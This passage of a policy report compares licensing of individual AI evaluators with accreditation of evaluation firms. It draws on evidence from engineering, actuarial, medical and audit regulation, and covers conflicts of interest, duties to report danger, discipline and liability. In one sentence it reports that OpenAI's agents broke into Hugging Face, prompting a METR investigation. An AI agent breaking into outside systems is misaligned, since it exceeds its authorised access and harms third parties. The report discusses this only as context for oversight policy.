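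Donors may have interests too, however. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces links between the Forum's members, the AI industry and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk. One person it describes advised OpenAI on policy and ethics before becoming chief executive of the evaluation group Guidelight. Such moves are hard to avoid in a small field where developers employ many of the experts. Banning all former employees would make assessors look more independent but might leave nobody able to do the harder tests.

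In a second post on December 3, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines AEF-1 itself and argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister runs an AI company. Halfway through the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary, and he also worries that a critical report would mean no more invitations. Bak-Coleman adds that the standard requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator.

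*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluation organizations that no frontier developer owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the developers, and that accept no reward tied to their findings. These conditions apply to organizations, and an accreditation body could check for nearly all of them. The job offer in Bak-Coleman's example, however, concerns an individual. A licensing board could require assessors to report any such offer and withdraw from the evaluation, and those who failed to report one could lose their licenses.

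A rule about future access is harder to write, because a developer can stop inviting an evaluator without giving a reason. Copying the actuaries' rule on replacements would reveal when a developer drops an evaluator, but the developer could still give the next evaluator less time or a more limited version of the model. Bak-Coleman concludes that AEF-1 cannot address this pressure, and neither a license nor an accreditation would do so without a legal right of access.

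## Which model better secures competence

Even an assessor fully independent of the developer can miss a dangerous ability if the tests are poor. Licensing boards guard against this mainly by testing people before they practice, while accreditation bodies do so mainly by checking organizations repeatedly. Evidence from other fields is mixed, but overall it supports repeated checks on finished work more than entry tests. That favors accreditation, although a licensing board could also inspect its members' work if it had the money.

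### What an examiner would have to test

An examiner could set written questions on statistics and the law. A more realistic exam would give the candidate a model, some computing power and a few days to find out whether the model could help someone grow a virus. Marking that exam would be hard, because a candidate who found no such ability might be right that the model lacks it.

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on 15 interviews with auditors, evaluators, standards writers and training providers between November 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees agreed that an assessor needs three kinds of expertise: technical knowledge, law and policy, and risk management. They disagreed about how much of each is needed and how to apply it. Most doubted that any one person could have deep expertise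 in all three, and they preferred a team of specialists to a generalist.

This supports accreditation, because only an organization can supply the whole mix of skills. Some of the necessary skills can also be seen only when people work together. A lawyer on the team has to explain a legal duty clearly enough for an engineer to design a test of it, and individual exams would not test whether they can do that. But an accreditation body could miss this too if it only checked résumés. One interviewee complained that a company could meet parts of ISO/IEC 42001 "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount", and a rule that firms must employ competent staff could have the same weakness.

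Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for individuals, in areas such as technical testing, risk management and legal evaluation, which people could add as their careers developed. The Alan Turing Institute's finding that governance auditors and technical auditors lack different skills supports this approach. A single exam for both would probably test each group on much that it does not use.

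A technical track would still need some settled content. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 publications on AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. Nearly two-thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and the proposals took more than 28 forms. Less than a third of the publications dealt with generative or general-purpose AI, and the search ended in November 2024, so practice at the frontier may have settled somewhat since.

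AI testing methods may also have changed since an exam was written. One evaluator interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that methods for testing agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were "80% non-overlapping" with methods for testing earlier generative models. Engineering boards can update their exams more slowly. The council that writes the American civil engineering exams generally updates their specifications every five to seven years, after surveying practitioners about the knowledge they need, according to ENR's *Civil engineer license exam update focuses on specializations*. An AI exam on that schedule could still be using a specification written before ChatGPT was released.

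### The credentials on offer

Several organizations already certify people in AI auditing or governance, and their requirements differ a good deal.

ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognized qualification, such as ISACA's own certificate for information systems auditors or an accountant's license, and pass a multiple-choice exam on AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, lets anyone take its AI governance exam. That exam is also multiple-choice and covers the relevant laws and how companies develop and oversee AI. Groves and colleagues say the IAPP exam is meant for people who work inside companies rather than for outside assessors.

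ForHumanity, a nonprofit, and BABL AI, a company that audits hiring software, each train auditors and certify those who complete their programs. ForHumanity's courses teach candidates to apply audit criteria it has written, often for a particular law. BABL AI's courses cover topics such as bias testing and risk assessment.

None of these credentials is a qualification in testing frontier models. A multiple-choice exam can show that candidates know what red teaming is (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but not that they would notice when a model failed a test only because the instructions were badly worded. The credentials are more relevant to a compliance audit like the one in Illinois, but even there they would not show that the auditor could tell whether a developer had properly run a biological test it promised.

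Nearly all the interviewees in *Going pro?* thought some form of certification or accreditation would help, but they disagreed on who should provide it, and many suggested their own organization. The interviewees included the heads of ForHumanity and BABL AI, and IAPP also took part. They agreed more widely that a government or a national accreditation scheme should back whoever did the certifying. One interviewee proposed UKAS for Britain.

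The interviewees also worried that the best evaluators would not seek certification. One said that many people "in the trenches" already had plenty of expertise and "don't need another certification". Groves and colleagues warn that if experienced evaluators went uncertified, a certificate could become a sign that its holder was new to the work. A compulsory license would avoid this, because experienced evaluators would need it too.

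Accountants have suggested that their existing license is enough. *A new frontier*, published in their professional body's Journal of Accountancy, presents certified public accountants as natural evaluators of AI systems. Although their license does not test them on AI, it requires them to have people with the necessary expertise on the team, which for AI includes an understanding of code, data security and testing. This is a sensible way to make one person responsible for a group's competence, but an accountant who knows little about frontier models may struggle to pick the right experts or to notice when those experts are wrong.

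### The exam that few software engineers took

American engineering boards have already tried to examine people in a fast-moving computing field. In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Some qualified on experience alone until the state stopped allowing this in 2006. Candidates then had to pass an exam in a different branch of engineering because no software exam existed.

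In 2007, NSPE, the Texas board and two organizations of electrical and computer engineers began working with NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, to promote licensing software engineers as a matter of public safety. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reported that ten state boards wrote in support of a new exam. Candidates first took the exam in 2013.

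Only 81 people took the software engineering licensing exam in its first five sittings, according to NCEES, the council that ran it. In April 2017 it drew 15 first-time candidates, while 317 people took the chemical engineering exam and 55 took the one in naval architecture and marine engineering. The council's rules call for a review when an exam draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. The reviewers recommended ending the software exam, and NCEES held the last sitting in April 2019. Engineering licensing as a whole was not in decline. NCEES's *2025 Squared* (2026) counts 29,838 people who took its professional engineering exams in the year to September 2025.

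Tim Miller, who ran the council's exams, gave two reasons. Few software graduates were taking the general exam in engineering fundamentals, which came first, so few would reach the professional one. And where boards did not regulate software engineering, it was "tough to get people to take the exam". IEEE-USA said the fundamentals exam was itself an obstacle, because many competent software engineers had backgrounds that did not prepare them for it.

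The episode is good evidence that people will not study for a license their employers and clients do not ask for. It provides little evidence about whether examiners can keep up with a changing field, because the exam lasted only six years and neither NCEES nor NSPE blamed outdated questions for its end. No one measured whether the people who passed wrote safer software. If a state allowed only license holders to sign frontier audits, demand would be less of a problem.

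The small number of candidates would still be a problem, though. Software engineering is an enormous occupation, but its exam failed because so few software engineers had a reason to take it. Frontier assessment is a tiny field, so even if every assessor took the exam, there might be too few candidates to meet the council's threshold of 50 after the first year or two. Exam writers also need a fair number of candidates to find out which questions distinguish strong candidates from weak ones.

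### Midwives, dentists and teachers

Some of the best evidence that licensing individuals can improve their work comes from the licensing of midwives a century ago. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied the American states that began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940. Of these 22 states, 18 had death records available from both before and after the change. Because the states acted in different years, the economists could compare trends in states that had just introduced a license with trends in states that had not. They also allowed for differences such as the number of physicians and the quality of water and milk.

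Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent. Midwives attended only about 40 percent of births before the First World War, so if the whole reduction was among their patients, those patients' deaths fell by roughly 18 percent. Before the laws passed, maternal deaths were not falling faster in the states that adopted them than in other states. Deaths from tetanus and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth did not fall with licensing, so a general improvement in hygiene is less likely to explain the result.

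Exams do not seem to explain why maternal deaths fell when states licensed midwives. In eight of the 18 states, a midwife could get a license after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer, and maternal deaths there fell by about 5 percent. They fell no more in states that required an exam. The fall looked larger in states that required graduation from a midwifery school, but that difference could be due to chance. Maternal deaths fell by about 9 percent in cities, where officials enforced the laws more strictly. The estimated fall in rural areas was about 4 percent and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

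In 1915 a midwife could save lives by washing her hands, not using forceps, and calling a doctor when labor went wrong. A county health officer could teach those rules, and an inspector could enforce them. Frontier evaluators have no comparable short list of practices known to work. Midwives also usually attended births alone, so their habits directly affected the result, whereas a licensed frontier assessor may depend on the work of a dozen others.

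England's experience was less encouraging. After the Midwives Act of 1902, trained and supervised midwives delivered a growing share of babies. Yet Reid (2012), in *Mrs Killer and Dr Crook*, points out that the national figures for stillbirths, early infant deaths and maternal deaths did not improve as expected over the next three decades. These figures are cruder evidence than the American comparison, because many other things changed over the same period.

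Studies of occupations that already require a license have often found little benefit from stricter licensing. Anderson and colleagues cite research finding that US Air Force recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than other recruits, and some evidence that those rules made basic dental care more expensive. This research compares strict licensing with looser licensing, not with no licensing, so it gives reason to doubt that a harder exam for AI assessors would be better than a basic one.

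A 2008 study by the economists Thomas Kane, Jonah Rockoff and Douglas Staiger examined how well an entry credential predicts performance in teaching. They used six years of pupils' test scores to compare recently hired teachers in New York City, some with ordinary certification and some without. A teacher's initial certification made only a small difference on average. Teachers with the same certification differed a great deal, and their first two years of teaching predicted their later results better than the certificate did. Schools can act on this finding because they get new test scores every year. A board that licensed AI assessors would have to create a similar measure, perhaps by having them test a model with a known flaw every year or two.

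### Accredited hospitals

Most American hospitals pay a private accreditation body, usually the Joint Commission, to inspect them. Others rely on inspections by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and Feyman, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected hospitals, using records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over.

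Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2 percent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 percent at unaccredited hospitals, a difference that could be due to chance. Healthcare Dive reported that the rate among surgical patients was 2.4 percent in both groups. Accredited hospitals readmitted fewer medical patients, 22.4 percent compared with 23.2 percent, but patients reported slightly better experiences at unaccredited hospitals.

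The finding suggests that private accreditation adds little to a state inspection, perhaps because the two have become similar. It does not show that inspecting hospitals is useless, because both groups were inspected. The study was observational, so the hospitals that chose accreditation may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

Pellegrini (2019), a supporter of accreditation, objected in a column for the American College of Surgeons that researchers should look at the outcomes accreditation aims to improve, and reported that 135 of 170 published articles with a statistical analysis favored accreditation or certification. This count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and researchers may be less likely to publish when they find no effect. An independent review from 2021, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, also leaned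 toward accreditation, with 15 studies finding better clinical outcomes and five finding no effect. Some of the favorable studies compared hospitals that complied closely with the standards to hospitals that complied poorly. Those studies show that following good standards is associated with better care, but not that accreditation caused it.

The choice of accreditation body may matter less than expected. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by a competitor, DNV, on 24 measures. Only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, and with 24 comparisons, chance alone would probably produce about one such difference.

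Inspection itself has a small but visible effect. The Joint Commission inspects hospitals without warning, so patients admitted during an inspection should be much like those admitted a few weeks before or after. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, found that about 7.0 percent of patients admitted during an inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.2 percent in the surrounding weeks. The improvement ended when the inspectors left. Staff apparently took more care while being watched, so an accreditation body that only observed AI assessors at work would probably see them at their best.

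### What inspectors find in financial audits

The PCAOB inspects finished audits and publishes the share with a serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion. It released the latest results, for inspections in 2025, in August 2026. This table gives that share at the six largest firms, from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

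| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

A licensed accountant led each of these audits, and a registered firm signed it. In 2025 the deficiency rate was still nearly seven times as high at BDO as at Deloitte, and a client could not have learned this from the license or the registration.

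The board chooses most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the percentages do not describe a firm's audits as a whole. A deficient audit also does not mean the client's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents audit firms, says only one restatement was connected with the 312 audits inspected at the six firms. An auditor may skip a necessary check on accounts that happen to be correct, and an AI evaluator who stopped testing too soon could be lucky in the same way.

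It is harder to say whether inspection makes auditors better. BDO's rate fell by more than half in two years, which is consistent with inspectors' criticism working. But Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) reports that the combined rate for the four biggest firms rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2022, even though the board inspected them every year. It then fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025.

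EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, questions that explanation. It puts the odds that EY's improvement from 2024 to 2025 came from sampling luck at about 1 in 6,000, so something must have changed, but it could have been the inspectors rather than EY's audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission had recently replaced most of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The article also suggests that someone removed findings from the draft reports, but describes this as speculation. Still, a deficiency rate depends on both how strict the inspectors are and how good the auditors are, and an outsider cannot easily separate the two.

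The board's inspectors found fault with 66 percent of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Auditors of brokerages must register with the board too, but it has not yet set up a permanent program to inspect them. Weaker inspection may be part of the reason for the high rate, but many of these auditors are small firms, which also do worse in the board's other inspections.

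For frontier AI, this record favors an accreditation body that reopens finished assessments over one that mainly reads manuals and watches assessors at work. A licensing board could also reopen reports its licensees had signed, but it would need inspectors, access to confidential files and a much larger budget than most such boards have. Either body would have few cases to learn from. If six developers each had one audit a year and inspectors reopened all of them, one bad audit would raise the deficiency rate from zero to 17 percent. The inspectors would have to explain what the assessor got wrong, because the public could learn very little from the rate alone.

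## Codes of conduct and disciplinary bodies

Inspectors can find careless work, but someone must also set assessors' duties to the public and punish those who breach them. Licensed professions put these duties in codes of conduct for individuals, while audit regulators mostly put them in quality rules for firms. American engineers, actuaries and physicians each have a different rule for what to do when a client wants to keep a danger quiet. Few members of any of these professions are ever punished under their codes.

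### When the client wants silence

Engineers have the strictest duty to speak up. Under NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, they must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the client or employer "and such other authority as may be appropriate". Engineers must also keep clients' information confidential, unless the law or the code authorizes or requires disclosure.

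NSPE's ethics board applied these rules in Case 89-7. The owner of an old apartment building hired an engineer to inspect its structure before a sale, and their agreement made the report confidential. The structure was sound, but the owner told the engineer that the electrical and mechanical systems violated safety codes. The engineer mentioned the violations briefly in the report and told no one else. The board decided that the engineer should have reported them to the authorities because public health and safety "must take precedence" over a client's confidentiality, as NSPE put it in a later case. NSPE cannot take away a license, but many state boards impose a similar duty on engineers in their own rules.

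Actuaries have much less freedom to speak. The Society of Actuaries' *Code of Professional Conduct* forbids them to disclose confidential information, even to warn of danger, unless the client or employer authorizes it or the law requires it. An actuary who thinks a pension fund will run out of money can refuse to sign the report, and must take reasonable steps to keep their work from misleading anyone. But the actuary may not warn the pensioners unless the fund consents or the law requires it.

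The American Academy of Actuaries' *Confidentiality* (2026) defends this rule by arguing that clients share more and better information with someone they trust, which leads to better estimates that benefit the public. The argument has some force for AI, because most developers can still decide how much to show an outsider. The Academy has only twice disciplined a member for breaking this rule. One had posted confidential information on an electronic message board, and the other was involved in an insider trading scheme, so neither case shows what would happen to an actuary who warned the public.

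Under the American Medical Association's guidelines, a physician may break a confidence if there is a reasonable probability that a patient will seriously harm themselves or an "identifiable individual". The guidelines permit this but do not require it, although some states' laws go further. The guidelines do not have the force of law, as the archived page *Patient Confidentiality* explains, but courts have drawn on them.

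The AMA also has rules for physicians whom an employer or insurer pays to examine someone. The physician must explain who is paying, assess the person's health objectively, and tell the person about any important incidental finding, such as a tumor. An AI assessor is also paid by one party to look for risks to another, but the people at risk are the general public, whom the assessor can reach only through an official or the press.

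All three codes call on members to report colleagues. Engineers who know of an alleged violation must report it to professional bodies and, where relevant, to public authorities. Physicians should normally report to the hospital first, but the AMA tells them to go straight to the state licensing board if patients are in immediate danger. Actuaries must report a serious violation that they cannot resolve with the colleague, unless doing so would reveal confidential information. That exception could apply to many violations, because actuaries learn about much of their colleagues' work through clients.

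Many professionals do not report colleagues even when their code requires it. A 2009 survey asked 1,891 American physicians about impaired and incompetent colleagues (Medical Xpress, 2010). About a third of those who knew of an incompetent colleague had not reported them, according to The People's Pharmacy's *Doctors Don't Report Colleagues*. The most common reason was a belief that someone else was dealing with the problem. AI assessors might well make the same assumption, since they work in teams and usually have a manager who has seen the same results.

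### What a firm must do instead

A firm's closest equivalent to a code of conduct is its quality management system, which sets out who may do the work, who reviews it and how the firm finds and corrects mistakes. The PCAOB's new standard for these systems, QC 1000, takes effect on December 15, 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). An audit firm must identify what could go wrong with its audits, design ways to prevent it and check that they work. Every year it must evaluate the system and report the results to the PCAOB on a form that key members of the firm certify (CPA Practice Advisor, *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year*), so even this rule for firms depends on individuals.

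The original version of the standard would have required any firm that audited more than 100 public companies to have at least one outsider, able to exercise independent judgment, review how the firm had evaluated its own system. Only 14 of the more than 1,600 registered firms were that large in 2023. The PCAOB postponed the standard for a year and then amended it in September 2026, and the Journal of Accountancy lists the removal of this outside role among the changes. The PCAOB (2026) said the amendments would reduce costs without compromising its duty to protect investors. Without the role, PCAOB inspectors remain the main outsiders who can challenge a large firm's evaluation of itself.

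A quality system does not normally require a firm to warn anyone other than its client. Congress imposed that duty on financial auditors in Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. An auditor that finds a probable illegal act must tell the company's management and make sure its audit committee knows. If the act is material and the company does not deal with it properly, the auditor must report to the full board, which has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board fails to do so, the auditor must send the commission its own report within another business day, even if the auditor resigns.

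### How a complaint proceeds

The table compares the usual procedure at a state medical board, the PCAOB, and the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline (ABCD), which the American Academy of Actuaries set up to serve five actuarial organizations. Medical boards' rules vary somewhat from state to state.

| | State medical board | ABCD | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a case | Anyone, including patients, hospitals and other physicians | Anyone with a complaint; the board can also act on adverse information | PCAOB staff, often after an inspection or a tip, which anyone can send |
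| Who investigates | Board staff, with physicians to review the medical care | The board, which can hold a hearing | Enforcement staff, who can demand documents and testimony |
| Who decides | The board, sometimes after a formal hearing before a judge | The actuary's own membership organization, on the ABCD's recommendation | The PCAOB, subject to review by the Securities and Exchange Commission |
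| Main sanctions | Reprimand, fine, probation, limits on practice, loss of license | Reprimand, suspension or expulsion from membership | Censure, fine, required reforms, bar on individuals, loss of registration |
| What becomes public | Final discipline, but usually not dismissed complaints | Public discipline, and yearly totals without names | Final orders |

The ABCD's chair and vice chairs review each complaint first and can dismiss it, with or without guidance to the actuary. More serious cases go to the whole board, which can dismiss the complaint, counsel the actuary or recommend discipline. The ABCD cannot punish anyone, so the actuary's own organization makes the final decision on discipline. That arrangement might look too friendly in a field as small as frontier AI assessment.

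Secrecy is a bigger problem at the PCAOB. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires the board to keep investigations and disciplinary proceedings confidential until they are final. This protects firms from unproven accusations, but it also lets a firm win new clients who don't know that the board has charged it. If AI assessors had the same rule, officials and the public could rely on a frontier audit without knowing that its lead auditor was contesting charges over the previous audit.

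### How often anyone is punished

The Arizona Medical Board's *FY25 Annual Report* (2025) lists 720 cases that the board's executive director dismissed in the 2025 fiscal year and 23 that the director sent to a formal hearing. These figures cover only decisions the director can make alone. The board's members discipline other physicians by agreement, and many complaints to medical boards concern rudeness or bills, so the figures do not show that the board is lenient.

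Better evidence comes from cases where someone else had already found a problem. In 2011 the consumer group Public Citizen looked at 10,672 physicians whose hospitals had revoked or restricted their right to practice there. State medical boards had taken no action against 55 percent of them. Some hospitals may have been too harsh, but it is hard to believe that they were in more than half of these cases. An AI licensing board could easily have the same weakness if audit firms dismissed poor assessors and the board never followed up.

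The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline's *Annual Summary of Activities 2025* (2026) reports that the board considered 24 inquiries that year, 19 of them new, and closed nine. Of those nine, it dismissed six (five with guidance), counseled the actuary in one and recommended discipline in two. Since 1992 it has recommended discipline in 61 of 716 closed cases, or about 9 percent.

The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline (ABCD) serves organizations with well over 20,000 members between them. At its 2025 rate, it would recommend discipline less than once every 50 years in a profession of 200 AI assessors. Actuaries may simply behave well, but a board has particular trouble learning when members fail to report their colleagues. Three of the allegations before the ABCD in 2023 concerned such a failure, according to its *Annual Summary of Activities 2023* (2025), and none did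 in 2025.

The ABCD is busier with confidential advice than with discipline, and the advice may be the most useful part of the system. It answered 114 requests for guidance in 2025, 31 of which involved the duty to report a colleague. Some actuaries asked what to do when management pressed them to sign defective insurance filings, and one asked about pressure from a program manager to alter a report. AI assessors have no comparable body to consult, but a professional body could set up such a service long before any state agreed on a license.

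The PCAOB has more power and uses it more often. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 37 enforcement actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before. Of these, 33 concerned the performance of audits, and they involved 27 firms and 12 individuals. Fines totaled $17.2 million for firms and $375,000 for individuals. The median fine was $175,000 for firms and $29,000 for individuals. About one firm in five lost its registration temporarily or permanently, and the board permanently barred individuals in a quarter of the actions against them.

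A disciplinary body can also punish both an individual and their firm for the same work. In December 2025 the PCAOB (2025) sanctioned Jennifer Crofoot, the partner in charge of four public-company audits, for violations involving audit evidence, and sanctioned her former firm over its quality controls. If the PCAOB could discipline only firms, Crofoot could have moved to another one and continued to work the same way.

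The PCAOB's severity depends a good deal on who runs it, however. The board imposed 76 percent of all the audit fines in its history during the three and a half years that Erica Williams was chair. In 2025, it finished 28 audit cases before she left in July and only five in the rest of the year. Part of the drop may have come from a rush to finish cases before Williams left, since the first quarter of 2025 tied the board's record. Because pending cases are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether her successors inherited no cases or dropped the ones they inherited. The current chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, also plans to change the board's inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

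### Whether a name on the report changes the audit

Discipline may matter less if a public signature makes people more careful. The Illinois Act relies partly on this idea, but two studies of financial auditors reached different conclusions about it.

Britain began requiring the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report in their own name for financial years starting from April 2008. Until then, most reports carried only the firm's name. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared companies' accounts before and after the change. They found fewer signs that managers had adjusted profits. For example, companies had lower "abnormal accruals" (the part of reported profit that neither cash nor the ordinary course of business explains), and fewer companies met an earnings threshold. Auditors also qualified their opinions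 more often, meaning they reported a problem with the accounts. Audit fees rose as well, apparently because of the extra care.

The United States chose disclosure instead of a signature. For audit reports issued since January 31, 2017, the firm has had to name the partner on Form AP, a separate public form. In *What's in a Name?* (2019), Lauren Cunningham, Chan Li and two colleagues compared companies affected by the rule with several other groups, to separate its effect from other changes at the time. They found little evidence that naming the partner improved audits or raised fees. Li worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between opposing groups of researchers.

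The difference may arise because a British partner signs the report itself, while an American firm fills in a form that few investors read. American partners were also already accountable in other ways by 2017, because their clients' audit committees knew who they were and PCAOB inspectors had been questioning them for more than a decade.

The other likely explanation is timing. The British rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors everywhere had reason to be careful and struggling companies gave them more reason to qualify their opinions. Carcello and Li tried to allow for other changes, but the American study was better designed to rule them out. However, the American study covered only the period just after that country's rule began, and a partner's public record takes years to build up. The British result is therefore encouraging but not very secure.

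Illinois is closer to Britain, because the lead auditor must personally certify the results. But with only a few frontier audits a year, most people in the field will already know who led each one, so a signature would have to work mainly by making the auditor think before signing. Even a simple naming rule needs someone to enforce it. The PCAOB (2025) sanctioned one firm that failed to file its forms on time for nine audits and filed them only after the board's staff contacted it.

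### A disputed danger under a confidentiality agreement

Suppose an evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement and then finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. The developer says that the graders scored the model too generously and that the company's filters would block such requests. The developer plans to release the model in two weeks and wants the finding left out of the report.

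Under the engineers' code, the evaluator would have to notify an appropriate authority if the developer overruled them and lives were at risk. But in the apartment case, the owner had admitted the faults, and safety codes defined what counted as a fault. An AI developer may be right to overrule the evaluator, and no comparable codes exist for models. It is also unclear who the appropriate authority would be, since CAISI has only voluntary agreements with developers.

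An evaluator who followed the actuaries' code could refuse to sign and leave the engagement, but could not tell anyone why. The developer could then hire someone else. The AMA's exception would not help much, because it covers threats to identifiable people. On a strict reading, it would not let the evaluator warn about a pandemic, which could endanger millions of people who cannot be identified in advance.

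A code for AI assessors could be based on the engineers' duty and use the timetable from Section 10A. The evaluator would put the finding in writing to the developer's board, which would have a few days to answer. A second evaluator, whom the developer did not choose, would repeat the most important test with the filters switched on. If the second result supported the first, or the second test was not finished by the release date, the evaluator would send the finding and the developer's reply to an official named in the law. The official would have to protect the developer's secrets and any details that could help someone misuse the model. The evaluator would need reasonable grounds to fear serious harm, but not certainty.

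Developers could object that such a duty would make them share less, which is the Academy's argument for confidentiality. If the law required an outside assessment and every assessor had the same duty, a developer could not avoid it by choosing a different assessor. While assessments are voluntary, a developer can decline to have one, and a voluntary code, like the one the British consortium is drafting, would not change that. Officials would also need enough expertise to judge the dispute and the power to delay a release, or the model would go on sale without any action on the report.

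The same duty could fall on an accredited firm, as it does on audit firms under Section 10A. A firm could better afford the legal costs of a dispute with a developer than an individual evaluator. But if only the firm had the duty, an evaluator whose managers sided with the client would have no duty of their own to invoke. This is a good reason to put the duty on both the firm and the evaluator.

### What a license would add to whistleblower law

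Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who choose to speak. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars large developers from punishing employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. It does not protect outside assessors, because they are not the developer's employees. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does cover outsiders. It lets a person give a trade secret to a government official in confidence without liability under trade secret law, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and building a dangerous model may not violate any law.

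A license would require assessors to report concerns that they would otherwise only be permitted to report, and an assessor who kept quiet would risk losing the license. The licensing board could also discipline people who pressed the assessor to stay silent, if they held licenses too. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) describes a case in which an engineer took concerns about a product to senior management, and a supervisor who was also a professional engineer fired him or her. The engineer then contacted a federal agency. NSPE's ethics board reviewed the conduct of both, which it could do because they belonged to the same profession.

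Whistleblower laws can give someone their job back, make an employer pay lost wages, and override a confidentiality agreement, none of which a licensing board or its code of conduct can do. An assessor with a duty to report and no legal protection would have to choose between losing a license and facing a lawsuit, so a legislature that creates the duty should extend whistleblower protection to outside assessors at the same time.

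A dispute at OpenAI in the fall of 2026 was partly about what insiders may tell an evaluator, though it involved employees rather than outside assessors. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early reports suggested that sensitive material might have gone to an outside safety organization, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). On October 9, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

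The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored. In a letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly. OpenAI has not said publicly which information it says they mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

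A license for outside assessors would not have protected any of the three. But METR could not have investigated the break-in without talking to OpenAI's staff, and an evaluator will learn less if employees think a conversation could get them fired. Congress has already forbidden aircraft manufacturers to stop members of their certification units from talking to the FAA. A similar rule could protect a developer's employees when they talk to an assessor whom the law requires the company to hire. The rule would have to specify what employees may hand over, because OpenAI says its researchers went wrong in what they handed over.

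## Liability for a wrong or harmful assessment

A disciplinary body can punish an assessor, but it does not usually compensate people harmed by a bad assessment, so they have to sue. The Illinois Act gives them no right to sue, so they would probably have to rely on the general law of professional negligence. The threat of a lawsuit can discourage ordinary mistakes, but it does much less to prevent catastrophes, because neither a person nor a firm can pay more in damages than they have.

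### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose an assessor tests a model only in English and reports that it refuses to help with cyberattacks. A criminal then gets the model's help in another language and shuts down a hospital's computers. To win a negligence case against the assessor, the hospital would have to show that the assessor owed it a duty of care, that the assessor's work fell below a reasonable professional standard, and that this failure caused the hospital a loss the law compensates.

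A court judges professionals by what competent colleagues would have done, not by whether they were right, and it usually relies on expert witnesses and published standards to decide. Assessors of frontier AI have few settled standards, and their field is so small that the expert witnesses might well know the defendant. Licensing or accreditation rules would give the court a standard to apply. For example, if an assessor tested a model in only one language, a claimant could point to a breach if the rules required tests in several, but the assessor would have a respectable defense if they did not.

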